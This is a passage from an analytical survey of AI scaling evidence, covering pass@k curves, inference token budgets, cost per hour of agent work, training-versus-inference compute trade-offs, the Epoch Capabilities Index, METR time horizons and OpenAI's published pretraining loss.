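The theorem also explains an exception, Meta's Llama 3 8B, against which the jailbreaking success rate rose faster than any power law. Every prompt eventually worked within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard ones. The same must happen on any finite benchmark if the model has some chance of solving every problem. If the list in the example stopped at 1-in-10,000 problems, 100,000 attempts would solve practically all of them. If the model can never solve some problems, the failure rate can't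 fall below their share of the benchmark.

Forecasters can use this result to save compute. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the distribution of p from a limited number of attempts and calculate the curve from it, instead of extending the curve directly. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method matched the accuracy of fitting a line while using 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute. But the far end of the curve depends on problems that the model hasn't yet solved, so the method has to assume something about how hard they are.

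### When no checker can find the right answer

Pass@k overstates what a user gets when no test suite or proof checker can identify a right answer, because someone then has to choose among the attempts.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. With 500 attempts, pass@k (the chance that at least one attempt is right) is 99.3%. But a user who picks an accepted answer at random has only a 17% chance of getting a right one, and more attempts don't raise that chance.

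Voting has a similar limit. If the right answer comes up 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes make a wrong result more likely. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one.

When an AI model judges the attempts, extra attempts can increase the error. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a simple regression model in which the judge's preferred answer can differ from the true one. The error falls steadily with more attempts if the difference is small, but if it is large, the error falls at first and then rises, because a larger set of attempts is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge overrates. They saw the same pattern when a small language model judged another's answers to school mathematics problems. With a judge trained to check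 each step of the reasoning, the error instead fell roughly as a power law.

### Larger token budgets

Most evaluations of current models allow one long run per task, with tools and a limit on tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised those limits far above the usual ones. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

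- **TerminalBench:** tasks on a computer's command line
- **SWE-Bench Pro:** changes to real software projects
- **FrontierMath:** expert-level mathematics
- **Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):** expert questions from many fields
- **HealthBench:** medical conversations, which a model grades against doctors' criteria

Each model could summarise its earlier work when the record grew too long, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the system reported whether each submission was correct (or, on HealthBench, its score). In the other half, it confirmed only that it had saved the submission. The best submission counted in both conditions, and each model made five runs per task under each.

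The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the tested budget. The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
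| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond the usual budgets. That is misleading for TerminalBench, because its budget rose by only 37%. Its curve is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's per tenfold increase in budget. The FrontierMath figure is rough, because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

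They also checked whether each curve was still rising at the end, and counted it as flat if its slope over the last doubling of the token budget was less than one point per tenfold increase. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench. All ten models tested on an earlier set of hacking puzzles were also still improving, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, as were three of five in a simulated 32-step cyberattack with up to 100 million. Of the other two, the oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newest had levelled off after completing most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early and later ones mostly kept rising. On HealthBench, all six were flat within 16,000 tokens.

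A plateau can come from the rules of a test as well as from the model. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns or time can flatten a curve by ending runs that were still making progress, though they don't demonstrate this in their own data. Their experiment used a different stopping rule, which ended a run once the model had submitted at least three equivalent answers in a row. When models received no feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where it ended 66%. On most of these curves, the models therefore stopped producing new answers long before they used up their tokens.

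Independent runs often produced new answers. When the researchers split the same total budget into ten such runs, the success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on HLE. It rose by only three to six points on the other three benchmarks, where each run needs many tokens to make progress. HealthBench's curve is therefore flat for one long run but steep for repeated runs. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, so they also depend on having a way to identify the correct answer.

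Feedback during a run mattered most on HLE. The success rate rose by 25 points between the first and last submissions when the model was told which answers were wrong, and by 9 points when it wasn't.

To compare older and newer models, McFadyen and colleagues divided progress into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, *reliability* is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and *efficiency* is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks (the five above and the hacking puzzles), with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the puzzles. Reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four but not clearly on FrontierMath or HLE, where models often benefit from the largest budgets.

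Progress looks smaller at low token budgets. If newer models mainly solve harder tasks, and those tasks take many tokens, a test with a tight limit misses much of the improvement. Newer models gained less than older models from ten separate runs, and on FrontierMath three of the newer ones did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

### Charts with a logarithmic cost axis

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, it published a chart on which accuracy in a mathematics competition rises in a nearly straight line as inference compute grows. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that many readers mistook this for healthy, steady progress.

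Bradley Brown and colleagues' curves for simple repetition are also nearly straight on such a chart between about 20% and 80%, so the o1 chart alone can't show that the model does better than repeated attempts. Ord guesses that it does, but notes that OpenAI published no numbers on the cost axis.

Ord's main example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. OpenAI's scores rose from 32% with o1 to 88% with o3 within about three months. But the 88% run used more than a thousand times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person solves one for $3. If the cost of a given result falls fourfold a year, it takes five years to fall a thousandfold. Ord therefore reads the o3 result as a preview of what a thousandth of the money would buy around 2030. OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles, which makes the comparison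 even less fair.

The five-year figure depends on the fourfold rate, which Ord took from trends in training and hardware. Whatever that rate is, a score can rise because a developer moves further along the same curve or because it has found a better one, and only a comparison at equal cost can distinguish the two. Ord regards a higher plateau or a steeper slope as a better sign of progress than a curve that has only shifted to lower cost.

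Ord tried to separate the two effects of training models to reason. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, he attributed 9 points of the gain to better performance at equal inference compute and 15 points to the use of more compute. On a mathematics benchmark, the figures were 4 and 45 points. He cautions that the mathematics split relies on a straight trend line near one of the limits of the scale, where a sigmoid would probably fit better.

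### What an agent costs per hour of human work

When METR measures time horizons, it lets each model work until its performance stops improving, regardless of cost. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to estimate a model's hourly rate, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the hours a human would need for it.

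With logarithmic scales on both axes, a constant hourly rate is a line with a slope of 1. Human engineers follow such a line, at $120 an hour at best, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. An AI agent's curve starts out steeper and then flattens. Ord calls the point where the slope is 1 the *sweet spot*, because the hourly rate is lowest there. He puts the *saturation point* where the slope is 0.1, so 10% more spending extends the horizon by only 1%.

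At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (o3). Near their plateaus, they were often 10 to 100 times as expensive. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. Its cost per task therefore rose about 25-fold, from $10 to $240, while task length grew 2.7-fold. Over that range, the horizon grows roughly as the 0.3 power of spending, so doubling it takes about ten times the money.

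Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord infers from this that rising and eventually unsustainable spending has driven part of METR's trend, and that practical use will fall further behind the headline figures. He calls the evidence moderate. It covers only a few models, he didn't plot the rates against release dates, and METR had only estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models. He suspects those estimates are too high.

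In a reply, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt objects that bigger tasks naturally take more work. If an agent moves from one-hour tasks at $1 to eight-hour tasks at $8, its spending per task grows eightfold, but it still costs less than 1% of what a human would charge. This kind of progress can continue without making AI less competitive. If the agent instead needs $480 for the eight-hour task, its cost rises from under 1% to half of the human's, and another such increase would make it more expensive than the human. Greenblatt would count only this second case as inference scaling, and he suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind.

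Both sides agree that the question is whether spending per task grows faster than task length. Ord provides some evidence that it does, but his data compare models from several developers and don't show a trend over time. Redwood Research illustrates its case with invented data and presents its conclusion as a suspicion. The two views may describe different parts of the curve. Greenblatt expects cost and task length to rise together until returns level off, while METR's headline figures come from the plateau, where GPT-5's costs rose much faster than its horizon.

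Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that high costs may not last. Every model in Ord's comparison was the best available at release, so the comparison can't show how quickly the cost of reaching a given time horizon falls afterwards. Smaller models catch up with larger ones, partly because developers train them on the larger models' reasoning. Forecasts of when a task becomes economical should therefore add a delay to METR's trend. The dispute is over how long that delay is and whether it is growing.

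### Meek and mighty inference curves

The classification of metrics also applies to inference. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two models with equal training compute whose inference budgets grow exponentially at different rates. A metric is again meek if the gap between the two models on that metric closes in the long run.

| Metric, as inference compute grows | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k with a perfect checker | meek | cannot exceed 100% |
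| Nines of pass@k, if the power law continues | mighty | rises with the logarithm of k |
| Accuracy with voting or an imperfect judge | meek | has a ceiling, often below 100% |
| Benchmark score against tokens | meek | cannot exceed 100%, even if it is still rising |
| Time horizon of one model | meek, if the plateau is real | no limit in principle, but levels off in METR's data |
| Elo in Hex against search | meek | stops at perfect play |

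When the judge is imperfect, the class applies to the best result achievable within a budget, because accuracy may fall beyond some number of attempts and a developer can stop at that number.

The benchmark from the first table shows how the top two rows fit together. Suppose two developers use the same model, and one multiplies its attempts by 100 every year while the other multiplies them by 10. After one year, the first leaves 33% of problems unsolved and the second 65%, a gap of 32 points. After three years, the gap has shrunk to 14 points, but the lead measured in nines has grown from 0.3 to 0.9. That lead would keep growing only as long as the benchmark contained ever harder problems that the model had some chance of solving.

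Time horizon is unusual in that it behaves like a mighty metric as training compute grows but seems to be meek in inference compute. Spending more on each task can't extend a given model's horizon indefinitely, whereas a human engineer's horizon keeps growing as the employer pays for more hours.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

If training and inference compute both improve the same score, a developer can substitute one for the other. Jones measured this trade-off in Hex. He took players at various stages of training on the 9 × 9 board and varied the search tree they used during games from 1 to 512 nodes. Elo followed an S-curve as the search grew. A player with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth of the search compute to reach the same strength, until the tree was down to a single node.

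Jones was surprised that training compute and search compute were so easily interchangeable, since searching before one move takes very little compute compared with training. His explanation is that search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the player for every position.

Together with his earlier result of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute, this exchange rate implies a simple joint formula:

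Elo ≈ 500·log₁₀(training compute) + 425·log₁₀(search compute) + constant

The relationship can hold only between random and perfect play, but within that range a lead in training compute adds to a lead in inference compute.

Language models seem to trade training compute for inference compute at a similar but somewhat worse rate. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several techniques, such as removing parameters from a finished model or having a model reason step by step. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* summarises their results and Jones's by saying that ten times the inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute.

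MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared released models and found a rate in the same range. Using a tenth of the training compute required about 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude) as much inference compute. The rate also depended on the task, with larger models gaining more from each token on long, hard tasks and smaller models gaining more on easy ones.

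At that rate, more inference can make up for a short lead in training but hardly for a long one. Suppose one developer triples its training spending every year and another keeps its spending constant. After three years, the second developer has 27 times less training compute and would need about 100 times as much inference compute per task to compensate. After ten years, it would need nearly five million times as much. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, inference can substitute for training only over a few orders of magnitude, so this would stop working long before then. MIRI found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget.

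### Joint laws for training and inference

An exchange rate describes how to trade training compute for inference compute while keeping performance constant. Predicting performance when both grow requires a single law that covers both, which Fogelson and colleagues left to future work. Two papers from 2026 supply parts of that law.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for repeated attempts to Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula:

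L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of −log pass@k over a task's questions, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Making k attempts takes 2Nk operations per output token, so a smaller model can make more attempts on a fixed inference budget.

The best model under this law is much smaller than usual and trains on far more data. To test this, Roberts and colleagues compared models each trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the best conventional model had 455 million parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. It had enough inference compute for two attempts and scored 27%. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, had enough for 27 attempts and scored 50%. Small, heavily trained models scored higher on all eight tasks, though on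 one of them both kinds stayed below 0.2%. They also scored higher on the three tasks for which the researchers trained the models further.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 85 conventional models, and it predicted the results of 21 heavily trained ones with an average error of 2.8%. An alternative that models accuracy directly and lets difficulty vary across questions had an error of 8.4%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the scores assume a perfect checker.

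The more accurate law can't be right for very large k, however. If a model has some chance of solving every question, pass@k approaches 100% on all of them and L approaches zero, but under this law L levels off at E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which depends only on training. The alternative law has the right limit but predicted the new models less well, so a forecaster has to choose between accuracy near the fitted data and the correct limit at very large k.

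The formula also treats attempts and training as separate contributions, so an extra attempt lowers L by the same amount for a weak model as for a strong one. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, gives a reason to doubt this. He analyses a simple learner that fits a linear function to data in which some examples are much noisier than others. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is approximately

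P·k^(−β) + Q·k^(−γ)

The exponent β reflects how many problems are intrinsically hard, while γ grows as the model's own error shrinks. For large k, the smaller exponent determines the slope. In a poorly trained model, the smaller exponent is γ, because the model's mistakes make many ordinary problems look hard. More training data raises γ until it passes β, after which further training no longer makes the curve steeper.

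The exchange rate between training compute and attempts depends on the number of attempts. Suppose training raises the effective exponent from 0.3 to 0.6. The better model then cuts its failure rate as much with 10 attempts as the weaker one does with 100, and as much with 1,000 as the weaker one does with a million. Levi advises investing in training until the exponent stops rising, and then in more attempts.

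He found the predicted rise and levelling off in simulations, in an image classifier, and in a small language model that learned school mathematics from a larger one. For the classifier and the language model, the only evidence is that the measured slope increased with training data and then flattened. The theory covers linear models that output a single number, and extending it to language models is still an open problem.

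Levi's model implies an answer to the question that Fogelson and colleagues left open. The frontier developer has more training data and makes more attempts, and both advantages raise its number of nines. At first its curve is also steeper, which makes each additional attempt worth more than the other developer's. But the exponent can't exceed β, so it is itself a meek metric, and the fixed-budget developer's exponent eventually reaches the same level. After that, the frontier developer's only advantage is its larger number of attempts, which keeps adding nines. If β is 0.6 and the ratio of its attempts to the other developer's triples each year, its lead grows by about 0.29 nines a year, however much either of them spends on training.

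This answer requires β to be the same for everyone. Levi notes that a stronger model may effectively simplify a task and so change β, in which case a lead in training would keep its value. Longer serial reasoning, which neither joint law includes, could also behave differently from repeated attempts. The newer models that McFadyen and colleagues tested gained less from separate runs and often gained more from one long run, so the return to serial compute may still be rising with each generation.

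## What released models show: benchmark scores, indices, time horizons and loss

Researchers also compare released models from different developers by plotting each model's score against its estimated training compute or release date. These comparisons cover frontier models, which few outside researchers could afford to train, and abilities that small experimental models lack.

The main weakness of data from released models is that training compute has grown over the same period that algorithms have improved, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose an index rises 14 points a year while training compute grows fivefold. If compute caused the whole rise, a tenfold increase in compute would add 20 points. If a tenfold increase adds only 10, compute accounts for 7 of the 14 points, and better methods, better data and larger inference budgets account for the other 7. Both explanations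 fit the trend equally well. Only models that depart from the trend, such as a small model released late, help to distinguish them. Developers also rarely publish their training compute, so many of the figures are outside estimates.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of two of these causes separately: better data and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, and trained small models on combinations of the two. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute, and six years of better recipes as much as using 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is below the 2.8-fold a year used in the earlier calculations, but it comes from runs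 that used one ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶-operation run.

### Benchmark scores against training compute

Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, fitted sigmoids to the scores of eleven model architectures spanning five orders of magnitude in compute, then tested how well the curves predicted the scores of models with ten times the compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. Tasks start to improve at different amounts of compute, and some improve abruptly, but averaging cancels out much of this irregularity.

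Even the 6-point error is three times the average error Krajewski and colleagues reported for their own training runs. Their models shared one design and data mixture, and their extrapolation was somewhat shorter. Owen's models came from developers who got different amounts of performance out of the same compute.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) works around those differences by reducing the standard benchmark scores of about a hundred public models to a few underlying measures of capability. Within each model family, these measures rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though some families needed more compute than others to reach the same level. Performance on harder tasks followed a sigmoid function of these measures. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the results of stronger ones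 well, including GPT-4's results on tasks for AI agents.

This method predicts one ability from others, so it can be used without knowing how efficiently a developer trains. Forecasting a future model's ability still requires guessing how far the underlying measures will rise, and the simple benchmarks become uninformative once models get nearly everything right.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

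Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed that last problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by joining many benchmarks into a single scale, the approach behind the ECI. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks. The statistical fit uses only benchmark scores and assumes nothing about compute or release dates, so a straight-line trend against either one comes from the scores and isn't built into the method.

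Steady progress on the index can look sudden on one benchmark and gradual on another, because benchmarks differ in how quickly scores rise with the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. At 14 points a year, the best models take 11 months to cover that range on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

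Comparing models within a family gives a rough check on how the index depends on training compute, because a developer usually trains all sizes in a family with similar methods and data. The table combines Epoch AI's scores with training compute calculated from C ≈ 6ND.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Increase in compute | Index score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
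| LLaMA | 7 and 65 billion parameters | 14-fold | 96.0 → 109.7 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 70 billion | 10-fold | 98.4 → 113.6 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5 and 32 billion | 65-fold | 87.3 → 119.2 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 405 billion | 50-fold | 115.4 → 129.0 | 8 |

The scores of the four original LLaMA models rise almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They are 96, 100, 107 and 110 points at about 4, 8, 27 and 55 × 10²² operations. But the scores are imprecise (the 90% interval for the smallest model runs from 86 to 103), and the slope varies more than twofold between model families. The curve for Llama 3.1 also flattens, rising 10 points from the smallest model to the middle one and only 3.5 from there to the largest.

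Frontier models gain 14 points a year while effective compute grows about 11.4-fold, or 13 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. This is within the table's range, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the yearly figure also includes gains from reasoning and inference compute.

The same rate implies that real benchmark curves are much steeper than the one derived from average loss. Going from a score of 5% to 95% takes about 130 times the effective compute on ARC-AGI and about 400,000 times on WeirdML, compared with 250 billion times on the derived curve.

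Between September 2024 and June 2026, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 136.6, for OpenAI's o1-mini, to 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's straight line through the record-setting models of that period predicted 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November put the new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, the top of that interval. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI had moved the index to a new statistical model a week earlier, according to its *Our latest work*.

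Scores also change when the method stays the same, because each new result enters a joint fit of all models. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points in an earlier version of the data and 153.1 in the September 2026 version. More seriously, some benchmark results come from the developers themselves, who can choose which results to publish and can train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI limits selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate the gap between open and closed models.

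### Has progress sped up?

A straight line since September 2024 does not show what the trend was before then. An Epoch AI analysis found that the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to rise 40% faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more strictly on four metrics: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon, a combined mathematics score and a combined WeirdML score. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each metric, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on later models, and repeated this with one more observation added each time. They judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months, so a flexible curve could not score well just by fitting past data closely.

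The index, the time horizon and the mathematics score all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But on each metric, several curves that keep accelerating predicted about as well as the two lines. Forecasters can therefore be fairly sure that progress sped up, but much less sure whether it is still speeding up.

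WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted such conditions. The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

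The label "reasoning model" also covers longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and larger inference budgets. These changes arrived within a few months of each other, so release dates can't be used to separate their effects.

A similar question arises about Anthropic's internal index, which METR estimated rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, assuming no jump. dprkay (2026) replotted the published points in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a jump alone could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones. The distinction matters for a forecast because only a steeper slope keeps adding extra points every year.

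Performance trends in released models are late evidence about what is happening inside a company. METR (2026) points out that an acceleration becomes visible only after a finished model has the new abilities, and that one must still work out how much AI, human researchers and training compute each contributed.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's first study of time horizons covered models released from 2019 to 2025. METR paid skilled people to do the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

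METR later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimates of the growth rate rose. It estimates that time horizons have doubled every 130.8 days from 2023 on, or grown 6.9-fold a year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons for several well-known models, which the table shows alongside Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Index score |
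|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155.0 |

The time horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and every three months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. But the last figure in the table is far less certain than the others, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.7 doublings apart, or 16 months of progress at the recent rate.

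### When a model outgrows the tasks

The interval is wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails.

A simple example shows how quickly precision disappears. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon. On a curve with that steepness, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task length, so a model with a 12-hour horizon has odds of 12 to 8 on an eight-hour task, or 60%. Now suppose METR had only ten tasks of eight hours and none longer. The estimated horizon would depend on the number solved:

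| Eight-hour tasks solved | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 3.4 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 8 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 12 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 32 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 72 hours |
| 10 of 10 | no upper limit |

By chance alone, a model with a true success rate of 60% could solve from three to nine of the ten tasks. The upper side of the interval is longer because each extra success raises the estimate more than the one before. Shorter tasks hardly narrow the interval, since such a model solves nearly all of them. METR can narrow it only with longer tasks, which take more human hours to time.

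Epoch AI's index can be used to check individual time horizon results. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The two models are 1.7 points apart on the index, which is about a third of a doubling in horizon at five points per doubling. Some of the apparent gain is therefore probably noise, and Lee reports that METR's own staff warned against relying on the horizon figure.

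### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon reveals almost nothing about real work. He relies partly on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, the model never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also criticises the group of people METR timed as small and unrepresentative.

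Automatic scoring probably affects measured time horizons a good deal. METR's *Notes* summarises a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. If people rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, true success could never exceed 50%, and the model would hardly have a 50% horizon.

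These objections concern the level of the trend more than its slope, and data from inside OpenAI suggest that the distinction matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

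A METR-style curve through each month's two points, with the tasks placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below the roughly six hours METR measured for GPT-5.2. The horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than on METR's chart.

At an 80% success rate, the same curves give time horizons of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The horizon hardly grew because the October curve is flatter. In March the odds of success on the shorter tasks were twice the odds on the longer ones, but in October they were only 1.6 times as high. These 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data and could be badly wrong. However, they agree with Naam, who argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart implies. Forecasts of when AI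 can work unsupervised depend on the stricter 80% horizon.

### Does the horizon follow the loss?

The chain of independent steps described earlier, which starts from the average loss on text, predicts that task length grows as C^0.155. Released models allow a rough test. If the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year and effective compute 11.4-fold, the exponent is

log 3.3 / log 11.4 ≈ 0.49

With METR's faster estimate of 6.9-fold a year, the exponent is 0.80. An exponent of 0.155 would give growth of only 1.46-fold a year. With that exponent, effective compute would have to grow about 2,200-fold a year to produce even the slower measured trend.

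Faster algorithmic progress can explain only part of the discrepancy. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Combining that rate with 4.1-fold growth in training compute lowers the measured exponent from 0.49 to 0.37. Even the highest estimate of catch-up progress, 60-fold a year, lowers it only to 0.22.

The risk of failure may grow more slowly than the length of the task. If the risk grows as length to the power k, the predicted exponent is 0.155/k. A k of 0.6, which fitted METR's data on AI agents, gives an exponent of 0.26. The square root that Arbuzov and colleagues propose (k = 0.5) gives 0.31. An exponent of 0.49 would require a k of about 0.32.

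Better recovery from mistakes would have a similar effect. To raise yearly growth from 1.46-fold to 3.3-fold, the share of mistakes the agent fails to fix would have to shrink by a factor of 2.3 every year, for example from 50% to 22% in one year. Nobody has measured that share across successive frontier models.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning extend what a model can do without lowering its pretraining loss, so that loss no longer predicts capability. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news article on figures published by Kaplan, reports that OpenAI's o3 has practically the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capability index. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that gap corresponds to more than four doublings.

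But this can't be the whole explanation. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, before any reasoning models, the horizon grew from two seconds to four minutes, or about 3.2-fold a year. The likelier cause in those years is that loss on the words that decide a task falls faster than loss on average text. The steepness of ordinary benchmark curves also supports this explanation. The value of 0.49 is therefore best treated as a description of how horizons and effective compute have grown together. It would hold in future only if reinforcement learning, inference budgets and error recovery kept pace with effective compute, and forecasts for a slowdown in compute depend on that assumption.

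### OpenAI's record of loss

Developers usually keep their pretraining loss secret. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The figures are log-perplexity, another name for loss, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki links specific loss values to particular abilities.

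| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | recent models | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | a later model | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | not yet reached | further major abilities, not known in advance |

The loss values span a narrow range. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rose from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. That ten-point rise separates models that can converse fluently from models that can produce new mathematics.

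The table doesn't establish that abilities appear at particular loss thresholds. Pachocki matched abilities to loss values after seeing the models, and he acknowledges that nobody could have predicted where these abilities would appear. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that loss and mathematical ability could be correlated just because everything improves over time. With so few models, it is impossible to tell whether an ability appeared at 0.76 or grew steadily as loss fell to that value. The experiments by Du and colleagues are better evidence for thresholds because they compared many models trained on the same data, but those models were far smaller.

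Pachocki also notes that nobody knows the floor of the loss on this code. As models approach the floor, the same fall in loss represents a larger advance. The following calculation gives the increase in effective compute needed for each step, assuming that the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.155), with the exponent taken from ordinary text.

| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
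|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 0.4 | 9-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.6 | 71-fold | 41-fold |
| 0.7 | 3,200-fold | impossible |

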